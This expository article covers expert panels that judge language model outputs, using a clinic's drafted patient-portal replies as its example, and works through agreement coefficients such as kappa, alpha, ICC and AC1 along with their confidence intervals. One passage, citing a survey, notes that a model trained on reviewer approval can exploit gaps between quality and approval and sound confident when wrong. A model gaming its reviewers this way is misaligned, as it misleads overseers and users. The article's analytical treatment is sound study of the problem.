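# Expert panels that approve or reject language model outputs: reviewer agreement, reliability and use in training

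## How an expert review loop works

An expert review loop uses specialists' judgement to improve a language model, a program that generates text. The model drafts answers to requests, a small panel of specialists, called reviewers, judges the drafts, and the developers use those judgements to change the model or its instructions. Then the model drafts again. One reviewer's judgement of one output is a verdict, and one pass from drafting to change is a round. Psychiatrists, lawyers, linguists and finance professionals have all judged model outputs in this way. Because the changes depend on the verdicts of a few people, it matters a good deal how reliable those verdicts are.

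In a well-studied case from medicine, several large health systems use a language model to draft replies to messages that patients send their clinicians through portals attached to the electronic health record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 90% of US health systems now have such a portal. The clinician sees the patient's message with the draft and either works from the draft or writes a new reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts from 2023 to 2025 and reports that in live pilots clinicians nearly always had to edit them before sending.

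Suppose a clinic sets up a panel of three clinicians, A, B and C. Each of them reads the same 100 drafted replies next to the patients' messages, approves those that could go to the patient unchanged, and rejects the rest. They work alone and don't see each other's verdicts until all three have finished. The clinic ends up with 300 verdicts, three for each reply. Three is an ordinary size for a panel. The studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed include panels of two urologists, four primary care physicians and six radiation oncologists.

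### One round, step by step

A review round starts with model outputs for experts to judge. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) describes a complete loop for business briefs about listed companies. The researchers put 520 finance questions to three chat models and showed reviewers the three answers to each question side by side.

Reviewers can't read everything, so someone has to draw a sample. For a sense of scale, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians at a single rural health system. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends a sample that resembles the inputs the model will receive in use, with extra difficult examples. Lee, Richards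 and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, deliberately chose varied messages and examined 201 AI replies to them. This approach captures unusual messages, but the sample's approval rate no longer estimates the rate in the clinic's inbox. Ling and colleagues ran their second round only on the 50 questions where first-round reviewers had agreed most, and they acknowledge that the gains may not carry over to questions on which experts disagree.

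The reviewers then judge the outputs, sometimes blind to where they came from. Blinding is useful because beliefs about the source may affect scores. In a study by Robinson and colleagues that Hu and colleagues summarise, replies labelled human scored higher on empathy than replies labelled chatbot, although the volunteers picked the true author only 59% of the time. Blinding can be full or partial. In *Read, Revise, Repeat* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2022), three linguists accepted or rejected suggested edits without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. The psychiatrists in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) knew that every answer came from a language model, but not which one. Clinicians A, B and C know that a model wrote all their drafts, but the clinic can still hide whether each draft came from the old version or the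 new one. From the second round on, the clinic needs to compare those two versions.

If A and B approve a reply and C rejects it, the clinic can go with the majority, have the three discuss it, bring in a fourth clinician, or keep the split on record. Settling it by discussion or by a further reviewer is called adjudication. Majority voting takes the least work, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* objects that it treats disagreement as noise when some of it may be informative. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports an example in which three psychiatrists rated 360 responses on mental health and disagreed systematically, each from a coherent clinical philosophy. Ling and colleagues found that a single answer took more than 60% of the votes on only 25 of their 101 pilot questions, and they suspect that many of the others had more than one legitimate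 answer. The clinic can't tell from a two-to-one vote whether C made a mistake or was the only one to notice a real danger.

Finally, the developers change the model's weights, its prompt or the rubric. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine which words the model produces. Developers first set them by training the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples that adjusts the weights to make similar outputs more probable. The clinic could fine-tune on its approved replies alone, or use a training objective that also makes outputs like the rejected ones less probable.

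A fine-tuned model can only be as good as its examples. Liu and colleagues, whose study is also in the review by Hu and colleagues, fine-tuned a model on 499,286 pairs of real portal messages and replies. Four primary care physicians then rated its answers to ten messages below those of the general-purpose models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also rated the human providers' replies below the general-purpose models' answers, so the fine-tuned model may have scored lower because it imitated the providers' replies.

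Revising the prompt, the instructions sent to the model with each request, is quicker than fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues report two attempts. After Yan and colleagues repeatedly revised their prompt, physicians accepted many more drafts. Afshar and colleagues got fewer "thumbs down" verdicts after revising theirs, but clinicians used the drafts no more often than before, which suggests that reducing complaints doesn't necessarily make drafts more useful.

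The rubric is the written list of criteria for a good output. Ling and colleagues had a language model compare the reviewers' comments with an existing rubric, strengthen criteria where the comments supported it, and add new ones only where the comments exposed a gap. When the rubric changes, reviewers in the next round apply a different standard, so the approval rate may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the model.

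Verdicts can also be used to filter edits without changing the model's weights. In the system that Du and colleagues built, only the edits that linguists accepted went into the next version of the document. Three other judges compared ten finished documents with human-revised versions. Their average score was 0.68 out of 1 when the linguists had filtered the edits, and 0.28 when the system had accepted all of its own edits.

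### Kinds of verdict

Approving or rejecting an output is only one way to record a judgement. For example, a patient might write that her new blood-pressure tablet gives her a cough and ask whether she may stop taking it. If the model drafts a reply telling her she may, a reviewer who dislikes the draft could respond in any of five ways.

| Kind of verdict | What the reviewer records | Effort | What remains unknown |
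|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | "Reject" | Lowest | Which part is at fault, and how serious the fault is |
| Numerical rating | "3 out of 10" | Moderate | Whether another reviewer's 3 means the same |
| Choice between two drafts | "The second is better" | Low, after reading both | How much better, and whether either is fit to send |
| Edit | Replaces "you can stop" with "please keep taking it until we speak tomorrow" | High | Which changes mattered and which were taste |
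| Written critique | "Nobody should tell her to stop before checking why she takes it" | High, if the reviewer is thorough | How to turn the sentence into a change in the weights |

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the best-known method of training on human verdicts), describes yes-or-no verdicts as easy to collect and interpret. But when a reply is good except for one sentence, the reviewer still has to approve or reject all of it, and training then treats the whole reply as good or bad. The World Bank's *Reviewer Feedback System* is a form for checking model-written explanations of odd values in statistical series. It avoids this problem with a third option, "needs review", and separate ratings for the classification, the explanation and the evidence. A reviewer can record that the classification is right but the explanation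 is misleading. Reviewers can also suggest a different classification and add a comment.

Researchers commonly assume that choosing between two outputs is easier than scoring one, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the popularity of comparisons to this assumption. Some evidence supports it. In the robotics experiments of *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), users found comparisons slightly but consistently easier than a sliding scale, at least when they could also answer "about equal". Reviewers in the finance loop took 20 to 30 minutes to vote and comment on ten questions. In the second round, where they also had to rate every answer from 1 to 10, five questions took a median of 21 minutes.

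It is less clear whether comparisons are also more consistent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* argues that numerical scores vary more between people and depend on the order in which people see the examples, while *RLHF Deciphered* cites work in which comparisons produced no better agreement than ratings. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares the two methods in law, with 51 lawyers producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices on the same set of outputs.

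A choice between two outputs doesn't record how much better the reviewer considers one than the other. In an example from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations*, a reviewer always values a cautious style of reply at 1. The reviewer values a bolder style at 10 in 40% of cases and, missing its merits, at 0 in the other 60%. The cautious style wins most comparisons, so training on choices favours it, even though the bolder style averages 4. Ranking several outputs at once only partly helps. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) considers rankings more informative than pairs and about as easy to collect, but they also omit the strength of a preference and the reasons for it.

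Edits and critiques contain more information but take more work. An edit also produces a preference pair without extra work, with the edited version marked as better than the original. Critiques can contain the most information, but busy reviewers write little. In the finance loop, the average suggestion for improvement was 12 words long, and nearly a third were blank or no longer than five words.

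Ling and colleagues expected critiques to guide revision better than votes, so they had a language model produce two revisions of each winning answer, one from the critiques and one from the votes alone. A hundred new professionals, who did not know which version was which, rated the critique-based revisions 7.33 out of 10 on average, the vote-based ones 7.29 and the originals 6.87. The difference between the two kinds of revision could easily be due to chance, though the critique-based revisions had the highest average on 22 of the 50 questions, against 10 for the vote-based ones. For a panel as busy as A, B and C, a quick approval or rejection with a comment on the rejections looks like a sensible compromise.

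### Why experts, and why so few

Crowd workers are cheaper and far more plentiful than clinicians, but they can all be wrong in the same direction. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with trained experts in judging supportive messages. The crowd workers agreed poorly with the experts and gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 components, possibly because lay readers give credit for good intentions. Hiring more crowd workers would not help, because averaging their scores does not remove a bias they share.

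Experts are scarce and have other work to do. Ling and colleagues estimate that an expert needs two to four hours to write a reference answer but less than five minutes to critique a set of existing ones, and this time saving is much of the appeal of a review loop. Even so, at three minutes a reply, clinicians A, B and C each spend five hours reviewing 100 replies in every round, and a fourth clinician would add another five hours.

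Ling and colleagues recruited 411 reviewers for their first round, paying 15 dollars for ten questions. They were able to recruit that many by accepting "semi-expert" reviewers, people who regularly read or write business briefs, whether or not they knew the particular subject. That is reasonable for judging whether a brief is useful, but a clinic checking whether a reply is medically safe can't relax its requirements as much.

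### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently another reviewer, or the same reviewer later, would give the same output the same verdict. Reliable verdicts can still lack validity, which is how well they capture the quality the clinic cares about.

Suppose a patient with back pain asks what he can take, and the draft recommends ibuprofen in clear, friendly words. Reviewers A, B and C all approve it. But the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and ibuprofen raises his risk of bleeding. All three reviewers made the same mistake because the review form showed only his message and the draft, not his medication list. A fourth reviewer with the same form would most likely have approved it too.

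Something close to this can happen in practice. One question in the finance loop asked for T-Mobile US's average profit margin over five years, and all nine reviewers preferred the same answer, which set out its figures in a table. There is no sign that the figures were wrong. But the reviewers were choosing the answer they liked best, so their agreement is good evidence of what finance professionals like to read and only weak evidence that the margins are correct. Ling and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the method for precise numerical checks without further validation.

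A mistake that reviewers share does more damage in a review loop than in a single test, because developers train the model on it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* points out that a model trained on approval can exploit any gap between what is good and what reviewers approve. Such models can sound confident when they are wrong, and reviewers tend to judge confident answers more favourably. Careful reading only partly helps. The survey cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

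When one reviewer approves a reply and another rejects it, one of them must be wrong if the reply is either safe or unsafe, but perhaps neither is wrong if they disagree about how directive a clinician should be.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about such panels comes in several forms. Statistical theory can establish how uncertain an approval rate from 100 replies is under stated assumptions, but not whether real reviewers satisfy those assumptions. In a reliability study, several reviewers judge the same outputs and researchers measure their agreement, usually with a coefficient that allows for chance. An error that all the reviewers share, like the ibuprofen reply, counts as agreement. Surveys of published papers show what researchers usually do and report, but cannot always distinguish checks that researchers skipped from checks they did not report. Only a study over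 repeated rounds can detect a reviewer's standard shifting or a model improving, but the cause is often hard to identify because the model, the rubric and the reviewers may all change between rounds. Experiments can identify the cause, for example by deliberately corrupting some verdicts and comparing the resulting models, but artificial errors may not resemble the ones clinicians make. Case reports describe loops in real use, including costs and compromises that experiments leave out, but they often lack a comparison group, and teams whose loops failed have less reason to publish.

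## How agreement between reviewers is calculated

Suppose clinicians A and B both judge the clinic's 100 drafted replies. They both approve 85, both reject 5, and disagree on the other 10. Each clinician approves 5 of those 10.

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of outputs on which the reviewers give the same verdict. For A and B it is (85 + 5) / 100, or 0.90. It requires no assumptions about the reviewers, but it can be high even when their verdicts are unrelated. In an artificial example from *Measurement in Health and Disease*, two observers each answer yes for 20 of 100 subjects and no for the other 80, and they agree on 68 subjects. Two people who each said yes at random a fifth of the time would also agree on about 68, because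 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, which measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what their approval rates would produce by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator of kappa is how far the reviewers' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) writes several rival coefficients in the same form, which differ only in how they estimate chance agreement.

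Cohen estimated chance agreement from each reviewer's own approval rate. Reviewers A and B each approve 90% of the replies. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the replies and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Their observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Suppose the batch had contained many more poor replies, and A and B had both approved 45, both rejected 45 and again split evenly on 10. Observed agreement would still be 0.90, but each reviewer would approve only half the replies, so chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. A and B disagree equally often in both cases, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.44 when nearly all the replies get the same verdict, which is called the prevalence effect.

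Cohen's kappa is meant for two reviewers who both judge every output and choose between unordered categories. They should work independently, because discussing the outputs would raise their agreement without making either a better judge. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, stresses that the two reviewers must be the same people throughout, a condition that published studies often don't meet.

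### Agreement on approvals and on rejections

The clinic can see where the low kappa comes from by calculating agreement separately for each verdict. For approvals, it doubles the number of joint approvals and divides by the total number of approvals the two reviewers gave:

agreement on approvals = 2 × joint approvals / (2 × joint approvals + splits)

When A or B approves a reply, the other also approves it 94% of the time (170 / 180), but when one rejects a reply, the other also rejects it only 50% of the time (10 / 20). In the balanced batch, both figures are 90%.

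These two percentages are probably the most useful numbers for the clinic. It set up the panel largely to catch replies that should not go out, yet B confirms A's rejections only 50% of the time, which the observed agreement of 0.90 does not show. The 50% is a rough figure because it is based on only 15 replies.

### Three reviewers and missing verdicts

With three clinicians, the clinic could calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair, but it usually wants one figure for the whole panel. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extended kappa to any number of reviewers. Each output must have the same number of verdicts, but they can come from different people, so a clinic with ten clinicians could have any three of them judge each reply.

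Suppose all three clinicians judge the next 100 replies. Of these, 80 get three approvals, 8 get two, 6 get one and 6 get none. The clinicians form three pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C). All three pairs agree on the 86 replies with three approvals or none, and only one pair agrees on each of the other 14. Average observed agreement is (86 + 14/3) / 100, or 0.907.

Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement by pooling all the reviewers' verdicts. Of the panel's 300 verdicts, 262 were approvals (0.873) and 38 were rejections (0.127). Two verdicts drawn at random from this pool would match 0.873² + 0.127² = 0.779 of the time. Observed agreement is 0.907, so Fleiss' kappa is (0.907 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779), or about 0.58. Counted by pairs in the same way, agreement is again lower on rejections (63%) than on approvals (95%).

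Real panels are less tidy. C may go on holiday after 70 replies, leaving 30 with only two verdicts, which Fleiss' kappa can't accommodate. Krippendorff's alpha can. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, in which several people code the same newspapers, broadcasts or other material. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

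alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha uses every pair of verdicts on the same output. The 30 replies that C missed still contribute A's and B's verdicts, and only a reply with a single verdict is excluded, because there is nothing to compare it with. Like Fleiss' kappa, alpha pools all the verdicts to estimate chance agreement, but it adds a small correction for sample size. The two coefficients are almost identical when every reviewer judges every output. Alpha is 0.45 for A and B's first batch and 0.58 for the panel of three.

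Two reviewers can agree on most items and still do little better than chance, as an example from Krippendorff shows. Two observers, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into two categories, 0 and 1, and agree on six. Of their 20 verdicts, 14 are zeros and 6 are ones, and pairs drawn at random from those 20 would match about 56% of the time. Their 60% agreement is only slightly higher, so alpha is only 0.095.

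### Graded verdicts and numerical ratings

So far every disagreement has counted the same. That makes little sense when verdicts have an order, as in the World Bank's form with its "needs review" option. Two reviewers who choose "approve" and "needs review" are closer than two who choose "approve" and "reject". Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, allowed for this by giving partial credit to near misses:

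weighted kappa = 1 − weighted observed disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance

The researcher chooses the weights in weighted kappa. Linear weights count a disagreement in proportion to the distance between the ratings, and quadratic weights count it in proportion to the square of that distance. On a five-point scale, a 5 against a 1 counts four times as much as a 5 against a 4 under linear weights, and sixteen times as much under quadratic weights. Researchers should report which weights they used, since the same ratings can give quite different coefficients. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal*, found in simulations that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on how many points the scale has.

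Krippendorff's alpha accounts for the type of scale with a function that sets the distance between any two ratings. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores it is the square of the difference, and for ranks it depends on how many ratings lie between the two. In an example from Krippendorff, four observers rate twelve items from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 possible ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as scores with equal steps between them.

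When reviewers give numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between outputs. Ratings vary for three reasons. Some outputs are better than others. Some reviewers are steadily stricter than others, a difference in severity. The rest is error: a reviewer's mood, a misread sentence, a particular dislike of one reply. The ICC for a single reviewer's ratings is:

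ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance from severity + error variance)

This version measures absolute agreement, so a strict reviewer and a lenient one count as disagreeing even if they rank every reply in the same order. The consistency version leaves out the variance from severity. If C scored every reply exactly two points below A, consistency would be perfect but absolute agreement would not. The clinic needs the absolute agreement version if it sends out every reply that scores 7 or more, because C's severity then affects which replies patients receive. The consistency version is enough if the clinic only wants to know which replies are best and the same reviewers rate all of them.

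There is also a choice between the reliability of one reviewer's ratings and that of the panel's average. Averaging the ratings of three reviewers divides both the severity variance and the error variance by three. Suppose the variance between outputs is 4, the variance from severity 2 and the error variance 2. The same ratings then give four different ICCs:

| | One reviewer | Average of three |
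|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Consistency | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The ICC of 0.86 applies only to the average of these reviewers' ratings, and only if differences in their severity don't matter. A clinic that had all three clinicians rate a trial batch and then let each work alone should use the 0.50. If a paper reports "an ICC of 0.86" without giving the version, readers can't tell which case applies.

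The ICC has its own form of prevalence effect. If the replies were nearly equal in quality, with a variance between them of 1 instead of 4, the single-reviewer ICC for absolute agreement would fall from 0.50 to 0.20, even though the reviewers were just as careful.

### The dispute over the prevalence effect

Statisticians disagree about whether the prevalence effect is a defect in kappa or useful information. In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes, which *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* examines for tables like A and B's. The first is that kappa can be low when observed agreement is high, as in the clinic's first batch. The second is that kappa can be higher when two reviewers approve at different rates than when they approve at the same rate, which seems odd for a measure of agreement. If A had approved all ten of the replies on which the two split,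 A would have approved 95 and B 85. Observed agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.46.

In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, PABAK. For two verdicts it is simply twice the observed agreement minus one, which for A and B is 0.80. The Holley–Guilford G-index, which Gwet discusses, is the same formula under an older name. Both paradoxes can be read off the relation between PABAK and kappa:

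kappa = (PABAK − P² + S²) / (1 − P² + S²)

P is the share of joint approvals minus the share of joint rejections, and S is the difference between the two reviewers' approval rates. For A and B, P is 0.80 and S is 0, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.44. Kappa falls as the verdicts become more lopsided, because P grows, and rises as the reviewers differ more in severity, because S grows. PABAK removes both effects by assuming that chance agreement is one half, whatever the reviewers' approval rates, so it only rescales observed agreement.

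Gwet's own solution is a coefficient called AC1. He assumes that a reviewer is either certain about an output, and then right, or else guesses as if tossing a coin. Agreement by chance can only happen when at least one reviewer guesses, and in that case the two agree half the time. Nobody knows how often reviewers guess, so Gwet estimates it from the overall approval rate *p* as 4*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 when all the verdicts are the same and 1 when they are evenly divided. Chance agreement is half of that:

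chance agreement for AC1 = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For A and B, *p* is 0.9, so chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.88. A later version, AC2, gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical, as weighted kappa does.

Gwet's main argument against kappa is mathematical. If two reviewers make mistakes independently, and each recognises acceptable and unacceptable outputs equally well, their observed agreement depends only on their accuracy, but kappa also depends on how common unacceptable outputs are. By his formula, if both reviewers are right 95% of the time, kappa is 0.81 when half the outputs are unacceptable, 0.45 when 5% are, and 0.14 when 1% are. Gwet considers this erratic and argues that AC1 comes closer to the true reliability when one verdict is rare. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) goes further and concludes that AC1 is always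 appropriate, partly because its values stay in line with observed agreement.

But kappa's fall in this example also reflects a change that matters to the clinic. The clinicians are as skilled as before, but their rejections become less reliable as unacceptable replies become rarer. When half the replies are unacceptable, only 5% of the rejections are mistakes. That share rises to half when 5% of replies are unacceptable, and to 84% when 1% are, because there are more good replies to reject by accident. If the developers train the model on rejections from the 1% case, most of the replies they teach it to avoid will be good ones.

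When a panel agrees on nearly everything because nearly every output is fine, it has not shown that it can recognise the exceptions, and a low kappa or alpha correctly reflects this. That is the main reply to the charge that high agreement with a low score is a paradox. For Krippendorff, alpha is zero when observers can't tell the units apart, or when they assign verdicts as if drawing them at random from the pool of all verdicts.

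The strongest objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when reviewers approve replies without reading them. Suppose A and B each approve 90% of the replies at random. They would agree on about 82% of them, and kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.78. Gwet's model only allows for guesses that are evenly split between the two verdicts, so AC1 doesn't account for reviewers who guess "approve" nine times out of ten. Busy reviewers who see mostly acceptable drafts seem quite likely to guess this way.

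AC1 also depends on prevalence. Observed agreement is the same in both batches, but AC1 is 0.88 for A and B's first batch and 0.80 for the balanced batch. So AC1 rises as the verdicts become more lopsided, while kappa falls.

Gwet's own example can also be interpreted in two ways. Two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. They agree that 118 are positive and disagree about the other 7, so observed agreement is 0.944. A coefficient that pools their verdicts, as Fleiss' kappa does, is −0.03, which Gwet considers contrary to intuition. AC1 is 0.94. But the raters never agreed that anyone was negative, so if "negative" meant a dangerous reply, the −0.03 would be more informative for the clinic.

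Still, kappa's critics are right that it is unstable when one verdict is very rare. If the two raters had agreed on just two or three negatives, the coefficient would have been quite different. With so few negatives, no coefficient can show whether a panel would recognise bad outputs, because the reviewers had few chances to do so. The clinic could address this by adding replies it already suspects are poor, which would bring the batch closer to the balanced one, and using a separate random sample to estimate its approval rate.

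### A legal study with both coefficients

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *From Judgments to Issues*. They had a language model divide Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and describe the facts, reasoning and outcome of each. Two experts with doctorates in tax law independently scored 28 issues extracted from 20 judgments, rating each issue from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Most of the scores were 4 or 5.

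The researchers chose AC2 with quadratic weights as their main measure of agreement on these scores because they expected lopsided scores to make kappa unreliable. AC2 was never below 0.93. They also reported quadratically weighted kappa, which ranged from −0.11 to 0.74. They could not calculate kappa for the quality of the stated outcome because both experts gave every issue a 5.

| Quality scored | Identical scores | AC2 | Weighted kappa |
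|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the summary | 79% | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| Completeness of the summary | 86% | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Generality of the issue | 64% | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Legal language | 89% | 0.99 | 0.74 |

Generality has the lowest AC2 of the nine qualities but the second-highest weighted kappa. The experts gave identical scores for it less often than for any other quality, but their scores also varied more. Greater variation lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa for a given level of observed agreement.

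Piccioli and colleagues call this pattern a textbook case of the kappa paradox and consider AC2 the more faithful measure. They are right that the disagreements were small, but AC2 can be high even when two experts never mark down the same summary, as happened with the scores for form. Only one set of scores fits the experts' averages and their rate of identical scores. In that set, both experts gave a 5 to 22 of the 28 summaries, one gave a 4 to four others, and the second gave a 4 to the remaining two. AC2 is still 0.98 because most scores were identical and it gives 94% of full credit when one expert scores a 4 and the other a 5. The high AC2 is good evidence that both experts found the summaries well written, but not that they would agree on which summaries were poor, since there were hardly any poor ones to test them on.

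The choice of coefficient mattered much less when the scores varied more. The experts also counted how many of the model's reasons for citing a source were faithful to the judgment. These counts varied from issue to issue, and weighted kappa was 0.85 with quadratic weights and 0.91 with linear weights.

In another part of the study, each expert listed the legal issues in the 20 judgments before looking at the model's output. One listed 47 and the other 37, and all 37 were also on the first expert's list. Kappa cannot be calculated for these lists because nobody can count the issues that both experts left out. The researchers instead used the F1 score, a common measure in machine learning. For two lists, it has the same formula as agreement on approvals: 2 × 37 / (2 × 37 + 10), or 88%.

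### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often interpret kappa using bands that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch proposed the bands to discuss an example in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, and did not base them on the consequences of disagreement or on any study of how reliable diagnoses need to be. Caban argues that the bands have no special authority in evaluating AI.

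Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. He accepts firm conclusions when alpha is at least 0.80, and only tentative ones when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. These figures come from content analysis, where researchers must decide which variables are reliable enough to report. Caban adapts them to AI evaluation and suggests at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for judgements about safety or bias, and 0.80 when scores decide whether a system is released. Stricter thresholds make sense when mistakes are more serious, but the exact numbers are a matter of convention.

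The thresholds also don't carry over from one coefficient to another. On the Landis–Koch bands, A and B's first batch shows moderate agreement if the clinic uses kappa (0.44) and almost perfect agreement if it uses AC1 (0.88). By Krippendorff's standard, their alpha of 0.45 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Even with a single coefficient, Krippendorff's four observers miss his threshold of 0.80 if their ratings are treated as names and pass it if they are treated as scores. A clinic that chose its coefficient after seeing the results could therefore rate the same panel as good or bad.

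The accuracy reviewers need to reach a given kappa depends on how many of the replies are unacceptable. Under Gwet's assumptions, two equally accurate clinicians must each be right about 95% of the time to reach a kappa of 0.80 when half the replies are unacceptable, and about 99% of the time when only 5% are. A threshold that is reasonable for a balanced test batch may therefore be too high for the clinic's ordinary inbox.

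The clinic would do better to decide before the first round how it will use the verdicts and which mistakes would do harm. If a wrongly approved reply could injure a patient, the clinic could set a minimum for agreement on rejections and treat the overall coefficient as secondary.

### Choosing a coefficient

The choice of agreement coefficient depends mainly on how many reviewers judge each output, whether any verdicts are missing and what kind of scale the reviewers use. Any coefficient should appear with the observed agreement and the distribution of verdicts, because without them a reader can't tell whether a low value comes from frequent disagreement or from one verdict being much more common than the others.

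| Design | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| The same two reviewers approve or reject every output | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two reviewers, verdicts in order | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated |
| Three or more verdicts on every output, always the same number, no order | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more reviewers, verdicts in order | Krippendorff's alpha for ranks |
| Some verdicts missing, or a varying number per output | Krippendorff's alpha, with the distance function stated |
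| Numerical ratings, one reviewer per output in use | ICC for a single reviewer, absolute agreement |
| Numerical ratings, panel average in use | ICC for the average: absolute agreement for a fixed cut-off, consistency for ranking only |
| Nearly all verdicts the same | Agreement by verdict, with kappa and AC1 side by side (weighted kappa and AC2 for graded verdicts) |

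## What a small panel can establish

Clinicians A and B had a kappa of 0.44 on 100 replies. Another 100 replies from the same inbox would have given a different value, and another pair of clinicians might have given a very different one. The usual confidence intervals for agreement cover only the uncertainty from sampling the replies.

### Confidence intervals

For a large sample of *n* outputs, the standard error of kappa is roughly:

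standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / *n*) / (1 − chance agreement)

For A and B, the standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) / 0.18, or 0.167. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.12 to 0.77, which is anything from slight to substantial agreement on the Landis–Koch bands. The formula treats chance agreement as known, although the clinic estimates it from the same 100 replies. A fuller formula that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969 allows for this and gives 0.16 to 0.73, which still ranges from slight to substantial.

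Precision grows only with the square root of the sample size. To estimate kappa to within 0.10, A and B would need to judge about 1,070 replies. At three minutes each, that is more than 50 hours of reading per clinician.

Simple percentages are easier to estimate, provided they don't concern rare events. If the panel approves 90 of 100 replies, the 95% interval for the approval rate is about 83% to 94%. But A and B's 50% agreement on rejections comes from only 15 replies, and its interval is about 26% to 74%. If the panel finds no dangerous replies among 100, the true rate could still be 3%, because at that rate about one batch in twenty would contain none. Comparisons between rounds are weaker still. If approvals rise from 90% in one batch of 100 to 95% in the next, the interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12.

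A small sample can be enough when agreement is very poor. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team independently labelled 90 items from abstracts and reached a kappa of 0.17. The formula above gives an interval of about 0.02 to 0.32, so 90 items were enough to show that the labels were unreliable.

The formulas are unreliable when a table contains counts as small as A and B's five joint rejections. The bootstrap does not use these formulas. A computer draws 100 replies at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some replies appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates kappa for the new batch, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Most of these batches would contain between 1 and 10 joint rejections. With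 ten splits, kappa would be 0.11 for one joint rejection and 0.61 for ten, so a handful of replies largely determines the result. The same procedure works for alpha, AC1 and the ICC.

However, A and B appear in every batch, so the interval describes how the same two clinicians would judge other replies, not how other clinicians would judge them. The computer could also draw reviewers at random, but this works badly for a panel of three. Of the 27 equally likely ways to draw three reviewers with replacement, only 6 include all three people. The other 21 include someone more than once, which inflates the measured agreement because a reviewer's duplicate ratings always match.

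### Reviewers as a source of uncertainty

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, treats both the reviewers and the replies as samples from larger pools. The researcher divides the variance in the ratings by source, as for the ICC, but can also separate other sources, such as the day of the rating. The researcher then uses those variances to predict how precise a different design would be.

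Suppose the clinic wants to know the average quality of its drafts. If all the reviewers rate all the replies, the squared standard error of the panel's average is:

variance between outputs / replies + variance from severity / reviewers + error variance / (replies × reviewers)

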